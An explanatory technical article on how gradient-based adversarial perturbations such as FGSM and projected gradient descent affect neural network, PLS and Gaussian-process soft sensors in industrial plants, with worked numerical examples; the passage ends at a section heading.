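# Gradient-based adversarial perturbations against neural network soft sensors

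## What a soft sensor is and what an adversarial perturbation does to it

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that uses continuous instrument measurements from an industrial process to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the concentration of an impurity or the melt index of a polymer (how readily it flows when molten). This quantity is called the quality variable. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's inputs, chosen to make its output wrong. Computer scientists first studied such perturbations on image classifiers, and since about 2021 process engineers have computed them for neural network soft sensors. How much error can a small change to plant measurements cause when the person computing it knows the model's gradients, the rates at which the estimate changes with each input? Are deep networks more sensitive to such changes than two statistical alternatives,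 partial least squares (PLS) and Gaussian-process models?

### From plant readings to an estimate

Instruments for temperature, pressure, level and flow are cheap and mature. According to Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan's *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022), a plant can read them every few seconds, but measuring composition or viscosity usually means analysing a sample in a laboratory, and results are commonly 30 minutes apart. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a 2024 survey by Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, gives intervals of eight hours (one sample per shift) or 24 hours. Between results, a disturbance can push the product off specification without anyone noticing. A soft sensor uses the frequent readings to estimate composition or viscosity during that time.

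The analysis itself also takes time. Several soft sensor papers use a dataset from a debutanizer, a distillation column that removes butane from gasoline. *Semi-supervised Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2022) lists its seven inputs: the temperature and pressure at the top, the reflux flow, the flow to the next process, the temperature on the sixth tray and two temperatures at the bottom. Instruments recorded these every six minutes, but the butane analysis took 45 minutes, so *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) shifted the butane values by eight samples to align them with the matching input readings.

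A refinery in Bratislava provides a simple case to follow from beginning to end. It runs a soft sensor on a depropanizer, a column that separates light hydrocarbons into a lighter product at the top and a heavier one at the bottom, and the quality variable is the main impurity in the bottom product. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, give its form:

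impurity = a₀ + a₁ × (bottom pressure) + a₂ × (bottom temperature) + a₃ × (reboiler heat duty ÷ feed flow)

When new readings come in, the software divides heat duty by feed flow, multiplies each of the three inputs by its coefficient, adds the constant a₀ and displays the result as a concentration. If a later laboratory result differs significantly from the estimate, a bias correction adjusts a₀ to bring the next estimates closer to the laboratory value.

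Fitting the coefficients requires past readings matched to laboratory measurements, which are scarce. The refinery's records held 32,061 sets of online readings from more than two years of production but only 181 laboratory measurements, or about 177 sets of readings per measurement. The usual remedy, according to Lawrence and colleagues, is to discard the readings that have no laboratory value. *Operational Domains Governing Melt Flow Index Variability in Industrial Polypropylene Production* instead averaged a plant's readings over the steady production period that each polymer sample represented, to suppress noise and short fluctuations. Averaged training data will contain few brief, isolated deviations in a single reading, which is roughly what a perturbation looks like.

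Raw readings come in different units, so engineers usually scale them before fitting the model. Mojto and colleagues describe two common methods: mapping each input onto a fixed interval, such as −1 to 1, or standardising it to zero mean and unit variance. Other studies use the interval from 0 to 1. If the model's output is also scaled, the software converts it back to physical units before displaying it.

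The physical size of a perturbation depends on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose a column's bottom temperature ranged from 90 to 110 °C in the training data, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. On a 0-to-1 scale, a reading of 102 °C becomes 0.6, and a change of 0.05 equals 1 °C. The same 0.05 equals 0.5 °C on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.2 °C on a standardised scale. Two papers can therefore report the same perturbation size for changes that differ fivefold in degrees. Data cleaning can also affect the physical size. Mojto and colleagues removed 1,207 records from a plant shutdown before fitting anything. Leaving a shutdown in the data could widen an input's range, and the same scaled perturbation would then be a larger physical change.

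### The models

Plant measurements are correlated. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, explain that feedback loops and the transport of material through the plant make one variable depend on another, often with a delay. Ordinary regression can be unreliable on such inputs, because many different sets of coefficients fit the data about equally well. PLS instead fits a linear regression on a few latent variables, which are weighted sums of the inputs that vary along with the quality variable. The resulting model is still linear, with one fixed coefficient per input. For the depropanizer, PLS needed seven latent variables to account for 98% of the variance in eleven inputs. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Latent variable models in the era of industrial big data*, write that models of this family have clear principles, few parameters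 and short training times, but lack the capacity to describe complicated processes.

A Gaussian-process model keeps its training points and uses a function called a kernel to score how similar a new set of readings is to each of them. Its estimate is a weighted combination of the training values, and the scores determine the weights. The same calculation produces a variance, typically small near the training data and larger away from it, which gives an operator some indication of when the model is extrapolating. Lawrence and colleagues name this variance as a reason for the method's appeal.

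A neural network passes the scaled readings through successive layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on known examples. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of silicon crystal growth, uses a network with eight inputs and five hidden layers of 64, 48, 32, 16 and 10 units. This network has 5,973 adjustable numbers, while a linear model with the same inputs would have nine. The network's sensitivity to a given input also varies with the operating point, which a linear model's does not.

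Neural networks are more common in soft sensor research than in plants. Lawrence and colleagues counted papers on data-driven soft sensors from 2015 to 2023 and found that neural networks accounted for 48%, against 11% for PLS and 6% for Gaussian-process regression. They found no reports of industrial use among 87 papers on deep networks, but three for PLS and two for Gaussian processes. They caution that companies may not publish what they install. Guo and colleagues blame the slow uptake of deep soft sensors on the threat of adversarial attacks. This seems doubtful, because the challenges that Lawrence and colleagues list are scarce laboratory data, changing operating conditions and maintenance, not attacks.

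### Perturbations and budgets

Let x be the list of scaled readings at one moment and f(x) the model's estimate. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to x, so the estimate under attack is f(x + δ). The size of δ has to be limited for the attack to be informative, since absurd readings give absurd estimates in almost any model. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon (ε), and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ.

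The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single input. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, every reading can change by up to 0.05 at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an L2 budget of 0.05, if one reading changes by 0.05, the others cannot change at all. The difference between the two norms grows with the number of inputs. Changing all seven debutanizer inputs by 0.05 uses an L-infinity budget of 0.05 but an L2 budget of about 0.13. From here on, epsilon means an L-infinity budget unless another norm is stated.

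Guo and colleagues use the L-infinity norm on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Their procedure takes 20 steps of 0.0025, so no reading can move by more than 0.05, or 5% of its scaled range.

Neither norm contains any information about the process. Because each input can change independently, a perturbation can combine a higher temperature with a lower pressure in a way that the plant would never produce. Perturbations can also be inconsistent over time when a soft sensor takes past readings as extra inputs. For a sulfur recovery unit, *Semi-supervised Variational Autoencoder for Regression* uses each of five variables at the current sample and at five, seven and nine samples earlier. Each reading therefore enters the model four times, at different moments, and an attack that treats every input list separately can change it in four different ways. Results obtained with such perturbations are valid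 measurements of the model's sensitivity, but weaker evidence about errors that real instruments could produce.

A perturbation also depends on how much the person computing it knows about the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. (Process engineers use "white box" to mean a model built from physical and chemical laws, as do Lawrence and colleagues.) In a transfer attack, the experimenters train a substitute model on similar data, compute the perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the original model. For the substitute, Guo and colleagues train a smaller network to nearly the same accuracy. If a transfer attack causes little error, the original model may be insensitive, or the substitute's gradients may have pointed in the wrong direction for the original model. White-box tests rule out the second explanation, so they measure sensitivity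 more directly.

These perturbations change a soft sensor's inputs at run time, after training. They leave the fitted coefficients unchanged, so a fixed model's estimate recovers as soon as its inputs are correct again. Corrupting the training data, often called poisoning, instead changes the fitted model and so can affect every later estimate. The distinction is less clear for adaptive soft sensors, which update their parameters from recent samples. Less than a third of the soft sensors in Lawrence and colleagues' survey are adaptive.

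### Why regression differs from classification

Most of the theory and vocabulary of adversarial perturbations comes from classifiers, which assign an input to one of several categories. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it moves the input across a boundary between categories. *针对工业故障分类系统的单变量攻击及其防御* ("Single-variable attack on industrial fault classification systems and its defence") describes an attack that changes only one process variable to make a classifier output the wrong fault. This attack can be scored by its success rate, which was close to that of the strongest gradient-based white-box attacks on one dataset and higher on another, even though those attacks change every variable.

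A soft sensor outputs a number, so there is no decision boundary for a perturbation to cross. Almost any perturbation moves the estimate at least slightly, and the damage depends on how far it moves. One can set a threshold for a successful attack, such as moving the estimate by more than the product specification allows, but that threshold depends on the plant and has to be justified for it.

A more fundamental difference between soft sensors and image classifiers is what counts as a correct response. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so any change of label is a mistake. In a distillation column, a real 1 °C rise in the bottom temperature usually accompanies a real change in composition, and a good soft sensor must follow it. The correct estimate for the same readings therefore depends on whether the column became hotter or only the reading changed. Experiments on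 recorded data assume that the process did not change, so the original laboratory value remains the correct answer.

Insensitivity to perturbations is easy to achieve and worthless on its own. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models* includes, as a negative control, a model that averages the last few butane measurements. Perturbing the seven process readings cannot change its estimate, because it doesn't use them. Any comparison of robustness between two models therefore has to report their accuracy on ordinary data as well.

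### Measuring the damage

Two common measures of error for n samples with estimates ŷᵢ and laboratory values yᵢ are the mean absolute error (MAE), (1/n) Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), √[(1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]. Both are in the units of the quality variable, or in scaled units if the variable is left scaled. The RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an MAE of 0.3 and an RMSE of 0.46. An attack that causes large errors on a few samples therefore shows up more strongly in the RMSE.

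Clean error is either of these averages on unperturbed inputs, and error under attack is the same average on perturbed ones. The shift in the estimate, f(x + δ) − f(x), is easy to confuse with error, but it measures how far the output moved, regardless of the true value. Suppose the true impurity is 2.0% and a model estimates 2.1%, or 2.6% under attack. The clean error is 0.1 percentage points, the error under attack is 0.6 and the shift is 0.5. A less accurate model that moves from 2.5% to 3.0% has the same shift, but its error only doubles, while the first model's error grows sixfold. Ratios of error under attack to clean error therefore make less accurate models look more robust. A shift towards the true value can even reduce the error.

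The shift is easier to compute than the error because it needs no laboratory value. At the Bratislava refinery, one could compute the shift for tens of thousands of sets of readings, but the error for only 181. The shift also avoids the noise in the laboratory analyses, which Mojto and colleagues describe as large.

### A short history

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture. The following year Ian Goodfellow and colleagues traced much of the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of such networks and proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation in a single step.

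Research on adversarial attacks against soft sensors came several years later. Kong and Ge's *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* appeared online in 2021 and in print in April 2022. They present it as the first test of existing attack methods on industrial soft sensors, and they add two algorithms that target the model's output directly. Their experiments used an ammonia synthesis process. By 2024, Guo and colleagues had trained a soft sensor for silicon crystal growth on both original and perturbed samples to defend it against such attacks.

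## How FGSM and projected gradient descent work on a regression model

FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) both use the input gradient to decide which way to move each reading. FGSM moves every reading once, by the full budget. PGD takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one. A network with three scaled inputs is small enough to check by hand:

f = 3 ReLU(0.8a − 0.6b + 0.1) − 2 ReLU(0.5a + 0.4c − 0.3)

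The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinear function in network layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At a = b = c = 0.5, the two brackets equal 0.2 and 0.15, so f = 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Both brackets are positive, so the network is linear near this point. Raising a changes f at a rate of 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the same arithmetic gives −1.8 for b and −0.8 for c, so the input gradient is g = (1.4, −1.8, −0.8). For larger networks, software computes g by backpropagation, the same procedure used to compute gradients in training.

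### The largest shift for a given budget

For a small perturbation δ, the shift in the estimate is approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its input:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every input moves by the full ε, upwards if its gradient entry is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, so the largest shift is ε times the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the small network the L1 norm is 1.4 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 4.0, so a budget of 0.05 can raise the estimate by 0.20. The perturbed inputs are a = 0.55, b = 0.45 and c = 0.45, and the formula gives 0.50 for them, as expected.

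An L2 budget limits the length of δ to ε, so a larger change to one input leaves less room to change the others. The sum above equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore εg/‖g‖₂, which shifts the estimate by ε‖g‖₂. Here ‖g‖₂ = √(1.96 + 3.24 + 0.64) ≈ 2.42, so an L2 budget of 0.05 shifts the estimate by 0.12. This perturbation changes b by 0.037 but c by only 0.017, because c has less effect on the estimate.

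*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, to first order, the largest change a perturbation of size ε can cause is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. The paper states this result for a classifier's training loss, but it holds for any differentiable function, including a soft sensor's estimate.

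For a linear model such as PLS, the rule is exact at any budget because the gradient is the same everywhere. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves this using Hölder's inequality, which puts an upper bound on the sum, and the fact that some perturbation always reaches that bound. For a neural network, the rule is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that higher-order terms could dominate for finite perturbations, although the first-order term dominated in their experiments on image classifiers.

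### Worst case against random error

Suppose instead that each reading has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The variances add, so the shift has variance ε²(g₁² + … + gₙ²) and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂. For the small network at ε = 0.05, this typical shift is 0.12, compared with a worst case of 0.20. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that the worst case is larger because the contributions of the inputs add up under an attack but partly cancel under random noise.

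The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical shift is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. It ranges from 1, when a single input carries the whole gradient, to the square root of the number of inputs, when all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. The small network's ratio is 1.66, close to its limit of √3 ≈ 1.73. The limit is 2.6 for a debutanizer model with seven inputs, 4.5 for the sulfur recovery model with 20 inputs, and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. A soft sensor with a handful of inputs therefore cannot have the large gap between noise and attack that made adversarial images famous, at least while the linear approximation holds.

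The same factor of √n appears in results on how large a perturbation must be to cross a classifier's decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √n times larger than the smallest successful attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. Both papers measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length. A random perturbation of length ε changes each input by only about ε/√n, so the factor appears however the gradient is distributed across the inputs.

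The limit on the ratio also depends on what "random error of size ε" means. If the errors are spread uniformly between −ε and ε, their standard deviation is 0.58ε. They would typically shift the small network's estimate by 0.07, and the limit rises to √(3n). If each error is +ε or −ε with equal probability, the standard deviation is ε again, and in a model with few inputs the worst case can occur by chance. The probability that random signs give the largest upward shift is one in eight for the small network, one in 256 for the eight-input silicon crystal model of Guo and colleagues, and about one in a million for a model with 20 inputs.

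### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, designed FGSM for classifiers. On a regression model with squared error it works as follows:

1. Run the model on x to get the estimate f, and compute the squared error (f − y)² against the laboratory value y.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to the inputs. By the chain rule this is 2(f − y)g.
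3. Replace each entry by its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.

The factor 2(f − y) is the same for every input, so after step 3 only its sign matters. FGSM therefore raises an estimate that is too high and lowers one that is too low. Suppose the laboratory value for the small network is 0.25, so the estimate of 0.30 is 0.05 too high. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 raises the estimate to 0.50, and the error grows from 0.05 to 0.25. With a laboratory value of 0.35, FGSM lowers the estimate to 0.10, and the error is again 0.25.

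For a linear model, the best possible attack enlarges the existing error, because an attack in the opposite direction would first have to cancel that error. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact worst-case squared error of one sample as (|f − y| + ε‖β‖)², where β is the list of coefficients and the norm is the dual of the one used to measure the budget ε. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the L2 perturbation, which points either along the coefficients or directly opposite to them, depending on the sign of the existing error.

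FGSM is exact on linear regression, as it is on the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues discuss. On a neural network it is an approximation, and its main advantage is that it needs only one gradient per sample. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

### Attacking without a laboratory value

Most plant readings have no laboratory value to use as y. The obvious substitute is the model's own estimate on the unperturbed readings. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) made the same substitution in *Virtual Adversarial Training* when training classifiers on unlabelled data, and call the model's output a "virtual" label.

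With this substitute, FGSM leaves the readings unchanged. The error f − y is exactly zero, so the gradient 2(f − y)g and its signs are zero for every input. PGD started from the original readings never moves either. An experimenter could mistake this for perfect robustness. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) explains the general reason: a smooth measure of the difference between the perturbed and original outputs has its minimum at zero perturbation, so its gradient there is zero.

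One remedy is a random start, in which the experimenter first moves the readings by a random amount r within the budget. The estimate at the new point usually differs from the original one, so the loss gradient there, 2[f(x + r) − f(x)] times the input gradient, is generally not zero. The random move determines whether the attack then raises or lowers the estimate. If the move is (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the small network's estimate falls by 0.012 and the attack continues downwards. If b moves by −0.01 instead, the estimate rises by 0.024 and the attack continues upwards. The experimenter therefore needs several starts to cover both directions.

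The simpler remedy is to use the gradient g of the output instead of the gradient of the error. One run adds ε sign(g) to the input to raise the estimate, and another subtracts it to lower the estimate. Neither run needs a laboratory value, and together they give the range over which the estimate can move. If a laboratory value exists, the experimenter keeps the result further from it.

*Distributional Smoothing* uses a longer method that gives the same answer for a single output. It replaces the missing first derivative with the second derivatives and searches for the direction of greatest curvature. For squared error, the change near x is approximately (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)², which grows fastest along g and, to this order of approximation, equally fast along −g. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore evaluates the model in both directions and keeps the one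 that changes the output more.

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by using the estimate of a separate soft sensor, built from knowledge of the process, where they have no laboratory value. The two models' estimates are rarely equal, so the gradient does not vanish, but the direction of the attack depends on which estimate is higher.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD allows for the fact that a network's gradient changes as its inputs move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack on classifiers. In its L-infinity form it works as follows:

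1. Start at the original readings or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any input that is now more than ε from its original reading to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Step 4 is the projection. For an L2 budget, step 3 follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and step 4 shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, apply the L-infinity form to regression with squared error, taking ten steps of 0.025 within a budget of 0.1. The steps total 0.25, so an input can reach its limit and then move back.

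The small network shows why turning round matters. Suppose the aim is to lower the estimate as far as possible with a budget of 0.2. Linear theory predicts 0.30 − 0.2 × 4.0 = −0.50. FGSM moves the inputs to a = 0.3, b = 0.7 and c = 0.7, where the actual estimate is only −0.26. PGD with steps of 0.05, following the output's gradient downwards, takes this path:

| Step | a | b | c | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
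| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

The difference comes from a kink in the first ReLU, at the point where its bracket reaches zero. While the bracket is positive, lowering a reduces the estimate at a rate of 1.4. Once the bracket is negative, the first unit outputs zero and cannot go any lower, so a affects the estimate only through the second unit, where lowering a raises the estimate at a rate of 1.0. The gradient changes from (1.4, −1.8, −0.8) to (−1.0, 0, −0.8), so the best direction for a reverses. PGD follows the reversal because it recomputes the gradient at step 3. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the start, so it keeps lowering a past the kink.

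The linear prediction of −0.50 holds only if the first unit's output can keep falling. At FGSM's endpoint the first bracket is −0.08, which would contribute 3 × (−0.08) = −0.24 if the ReLU did not set it to zero. This accounts for the whole difference between −0.50 and −0.26. FGSM also misses the minimum by 0.10 because it moves a to 0.3, when the best value is 0.4. With b and c at their limits of 0.7, the first bracket is exactly zero at a = 0.4, and moving a either way raises the estimate. So −0.36 is the true minimum within this budget. It is not at a corner of the allowed box, so testing every combination of +ε and −ε would have missed it.

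For budgets up to about 0.14, the kink lies outside the box and FGSM finds the exact minimum. The kink never affects attacks that raise the estimate, so a budget of 0.2 raises it by 0.80, to 1.10, as linear theory predicts. The same budget can lower the estimate by only 0.66.

This asymmetry causes a problem for attacks on the squared error. Suppose the laboratory value is 0.35, which is 0.05 above the estimate. The gradient of the squared error then pushes the estimate down, and the largest error PGD can reach in that direction is 0.35 + 0.36 = 0.71. Pushing the estimate up would first cancel the existing error but then reach 1.10, an error of 0.75. Random starts can find this better direction because some of them put the estimate above 0.35. Running the output-gradient attack in both directions finds it directly.

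Mądry and colleagues studied how much the starting point matters for image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found many distinct local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. This suggests that the starting point matters little for classifiers, though they could not rule out rare, much larger maxima. The result is weaker evidence about regression, where the upward and downward attacks can end at quite different errors. If the laboratory value in the example is 0.25, the two directions lead to errors of 0.85 and 0.61.

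### Several quality variables at once

Some soft sensors estimate more than one quality variable from the same readings. Each output then has its own input gradient, and these gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix, J. A perturbation δ shifts the outputs by approximately Jδ. If the L2 norm measures both the perturbation and the combined shift, the best direction is the leading right singular vector of J, which J stretches most, by a factor equal to its largest singular value.

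Suppose two outputs have gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) with respect to two inputs. The leading singular vector gives both inputs equal weight, and its singular value is 3, so a perturbation along it with an L2 budget of 0.1 produces a combined shift of 0.30. A perturbation along the first output's gradient would shift that output slightly more, by 0.22 instead of 0.21, but would reduce the combined shift to 0.29. The difference is small because the two gradients point in similar directions. If they pointed in very different directions, a perturbation that shifted one output a lot might hardly affect the other.

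Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, build their attack on this calculation and give explicit solutions for several pairs of norms. If the L-infinity norm measures both the perturbation and the output shift, the perturbation takes its signs from the row of J with the largest L1 norm. With a single output, this is an output-gradient version of FGSM. They then evaluate the network at both +δ and −δ and keep whichever puts the output further from the true value, which deals with the asymmetry described above. Refining the result with a projected gradient search brought only a marginal improvement.

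The combined shift depends on the outputs' units. If one output is a percentage and another a temperature, rescaling either changes J and can change which direction is worst. The leading singular vector has a practical meaning only after the experimenter decides how many degrees of error are as bad as one percentage point.

Gupta and colleagues also let the budget depend on the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, which describes how they vary together. The largest first-order shift of a single output then becomes ε√(gᵀΣg). If the small network's inputs all have unit variance and a and b have a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier of ε falls from 2.42 to 1.14. The most damaging perturbation for this network raises a while lowering b, which now uses up far more of the budget because the two almost always rise together in the data. This helps exclude combinations of readings that the plant would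 never produce, although a covariance matrix only describes linear relations between inputs.

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives many existing attacks as special cases of one convex optimisation framework that covers both classification and regression. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) still uses singular vectors, combining several of them to control the order of a classifier's top answers.

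### Momentum

The direction of each PGD step depends only on the gradient at the current point, so it can change abruptly from one step to the next. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) smooth the direction by keeping a running total of past gradients. At each step they divide the new gradient by its L1 norm, so that steps with large gradients do not dominate, and add the result to μ times the previous total, where μ is a decay factor. They then move each input in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the total. With μ = 0 the method is ordinary iterated FGSM.

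Their results on image classifiers show where momentum helps. They computed perturbations on one network, Inception v3, and tested them both on that network and on a different one, Inception v4. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified:

| Method | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 |
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 |
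| With momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 |

Momentum more than doubled the iterated attack's success rate on the second network. The attack already succeeded every time on the first, so these figures don't show whether momentum would strengthen a white-box attack. Dong and colleagues argue that plain iteration gets stuck in poor local maxima specific to one network, while averaging gradients finds directions that several networks share. Guo and colleagues use momentum in their soft-sensor attack for the same reason, since it is a transfer attack.

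Momentum can slightly weaken an attack on a single known model. On the small network, four steps of 0.05 with μ = 1 move input *a* past the kink to 0.3 and end at −0.26, the same value as FGSM. Four steps without momentum reach −0.27.

Dong and colleagues set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so the inputs cannot leave the budget and no projection is needed. But an input then reaches its limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. In the table of PGD steps above, b does not move at step 4 because its gradient is zero there. If the run had ended there, b would have stopped at 0.65 without making up the lost step. Guo and colleagues' steps also add up to exactly their budget, so any reversal leaves part of it unused. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) includes a projection in the momentum update, which allows larger steps.

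### When gradient attacks understate sensitivity

A perturbation found by any of these methods proves that the estimate can shift by at least the amount it causes, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the estimate is robust, because the gradient may have been uninformative.

Flat activations are one cause. At a = 0.3, b = 0.7 and c = 0.3, both brackets of the small network are negative, so the estimate and every entry of the gradient are 0. FGSM then leaves the inputs unchanged at any budget, and following the output's gradient does not help. For budgets up to 0.033, no perturbation can activate either unit, so the estimate cannot change. With a budget of 0.2, however, perturbations can move the estimate anywhere from −0.30 to 0.60. A random start fixes this if it lands where at least one unit is active. Sigmoid units level off gradually and cause less trouble for FGSM, because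 a tiny gradient still has a sign unless the computer rounds it to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues add that people tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their steeper, nearly linear range because they train better there.

Badly chosen step sizes can also hide sensitivity. Ten steps of 0.001 use only a tenth of a budget of 0.1, while steps that are too large jump over the worst-case point. In the small network, PGD with steps of 0.2 alternates between a = 0.3 and a = 0.5, giving estimates of −0.26 and −0.22 and never coming near −0.36. Even the run with steps of 0.05 would leave the minimum again at step 7, and the estimate would rise to −0.29 or −0.31, depending on which slope the software assigns to a ReLU at exactly zero. An experimenter should therefore try several step sizes and save the worst-case point from each run, not the last one.

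Preprocessing is more likely to interfere with gradients in a plant than in an image benchmark. If the software rounds scaled readings to the nearest 0.01 before they reach the network, the output changes in steps, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation through the rounding returns zero for every input, even though a change of 0.05 still reaches the network as five increments of 0.01. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) lists such non-differentiable steps, along with random elements that make gradient estimates wrong, among the defences that rely on "obfuscated gradients". The usual solution, which *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes, is to keep the rounding when computing the network's estimate but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For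 rounding, the gradient calculation can ignore the step.

A white-box gradient attack is failing if random perturbations with the same budget cause larger shifts, or if a transfer attack does better. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that transfer attacks did better than white-box ones against classifiers trained on FGSM perturbations, and that the researchers who found this responded by adding a random step before FGSM. The worst-case shift also cannot shrink as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so an attack whose shift shrinks has missed the worst case. On the small network, FGSM's downward shift falls from 0.57 at a budget of 0.143, where it meets the kink, to 0.56 at 0.2.

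An upper limit on the shift has to come from the model's structure. Nguyen and Raff point out that if a model's output never changes by more than K times the size of the input change, no attack can shift the estimate by more than K times the budget. K is the model's Lipschitz constant. The small network has four combinations of active and inactive units, and the largest L1 norm of the gradient is 4.2, when only the first unit is active. A perturbation within a budget of 0.2 can therefore shift the estimate by at most 0.84 from any starting point. The upward attack shifted it by 0.80. Guo and colleagues' silicon crystal network has 170 hidden units, which gives 2¹⁷⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

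## What theory says about PLS, Gaussian-process and neural network sensitivity

For PLS, an upper bound on the worst-case shift can be calculated in one line. The bound for a Gaussian-process model is sometimes tight, while the simplest bound for a neural network is usually too loose to be useful. Fitting choices can change the worst-case shift itself severalfold within each type of model.

### PLS: one number for every operating point

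With centred inputs and output, a PLS estimate is b′x = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, where b is the vector of fixed coefficients. The gradient with respect to the inputs is b at every operating point. If each input can change by at most ε (an L-infinity constraint), the largest possible shift in the estimate is therefore ε‖b‖₁ everywhere, and the estimate rises most when each input changes by ε in the direction of its coefficient's sign.

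An engineer can therefore find the worst case from the coefficients without running an attack. The rule applies to the model's inputs, which may not be raw readings. For example, one input of the Bratislava depropanizer model is heat duty divided by feed flow, so a fixed error in the feed flow reading changes the estimate more when the flow is low.

PLS models can go wrong when their inputs are correlated. Suppose two thermometers sit close together in a column, and their standardised readings have a correlation of 0.999. One model averages the two readings, with coefficients (0.5, 0.5), and another has coefficients (4, −3). Both pairs sum to 1, so the models agree whenever the thermometers agree. Otherwise their estimates differ by 3.5 times the gap between the readings. On normal data that gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045, so the two estimates typically differ by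 about 0.16.

The two models' coefficients have L1 norms of 1 and 7, so an attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift the first model's estimate by at most 0.1 and the second's by at most 0.7. The worst perturbation for the second model raises one reading by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. If one standard deviation is 4 °C, this adds a disagreement of 0.8 °C between thermometers that normally differ by about 0.18 °C.

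Test data would barely distinguish these models. Suppose the averaging model is correct and the laboratory analysis adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averaging model then has an RMSE of 0.50 and the other model 0.52, a difference too small to detect with a few dozen test samples.

### How extra latent variables inflate the coefficients

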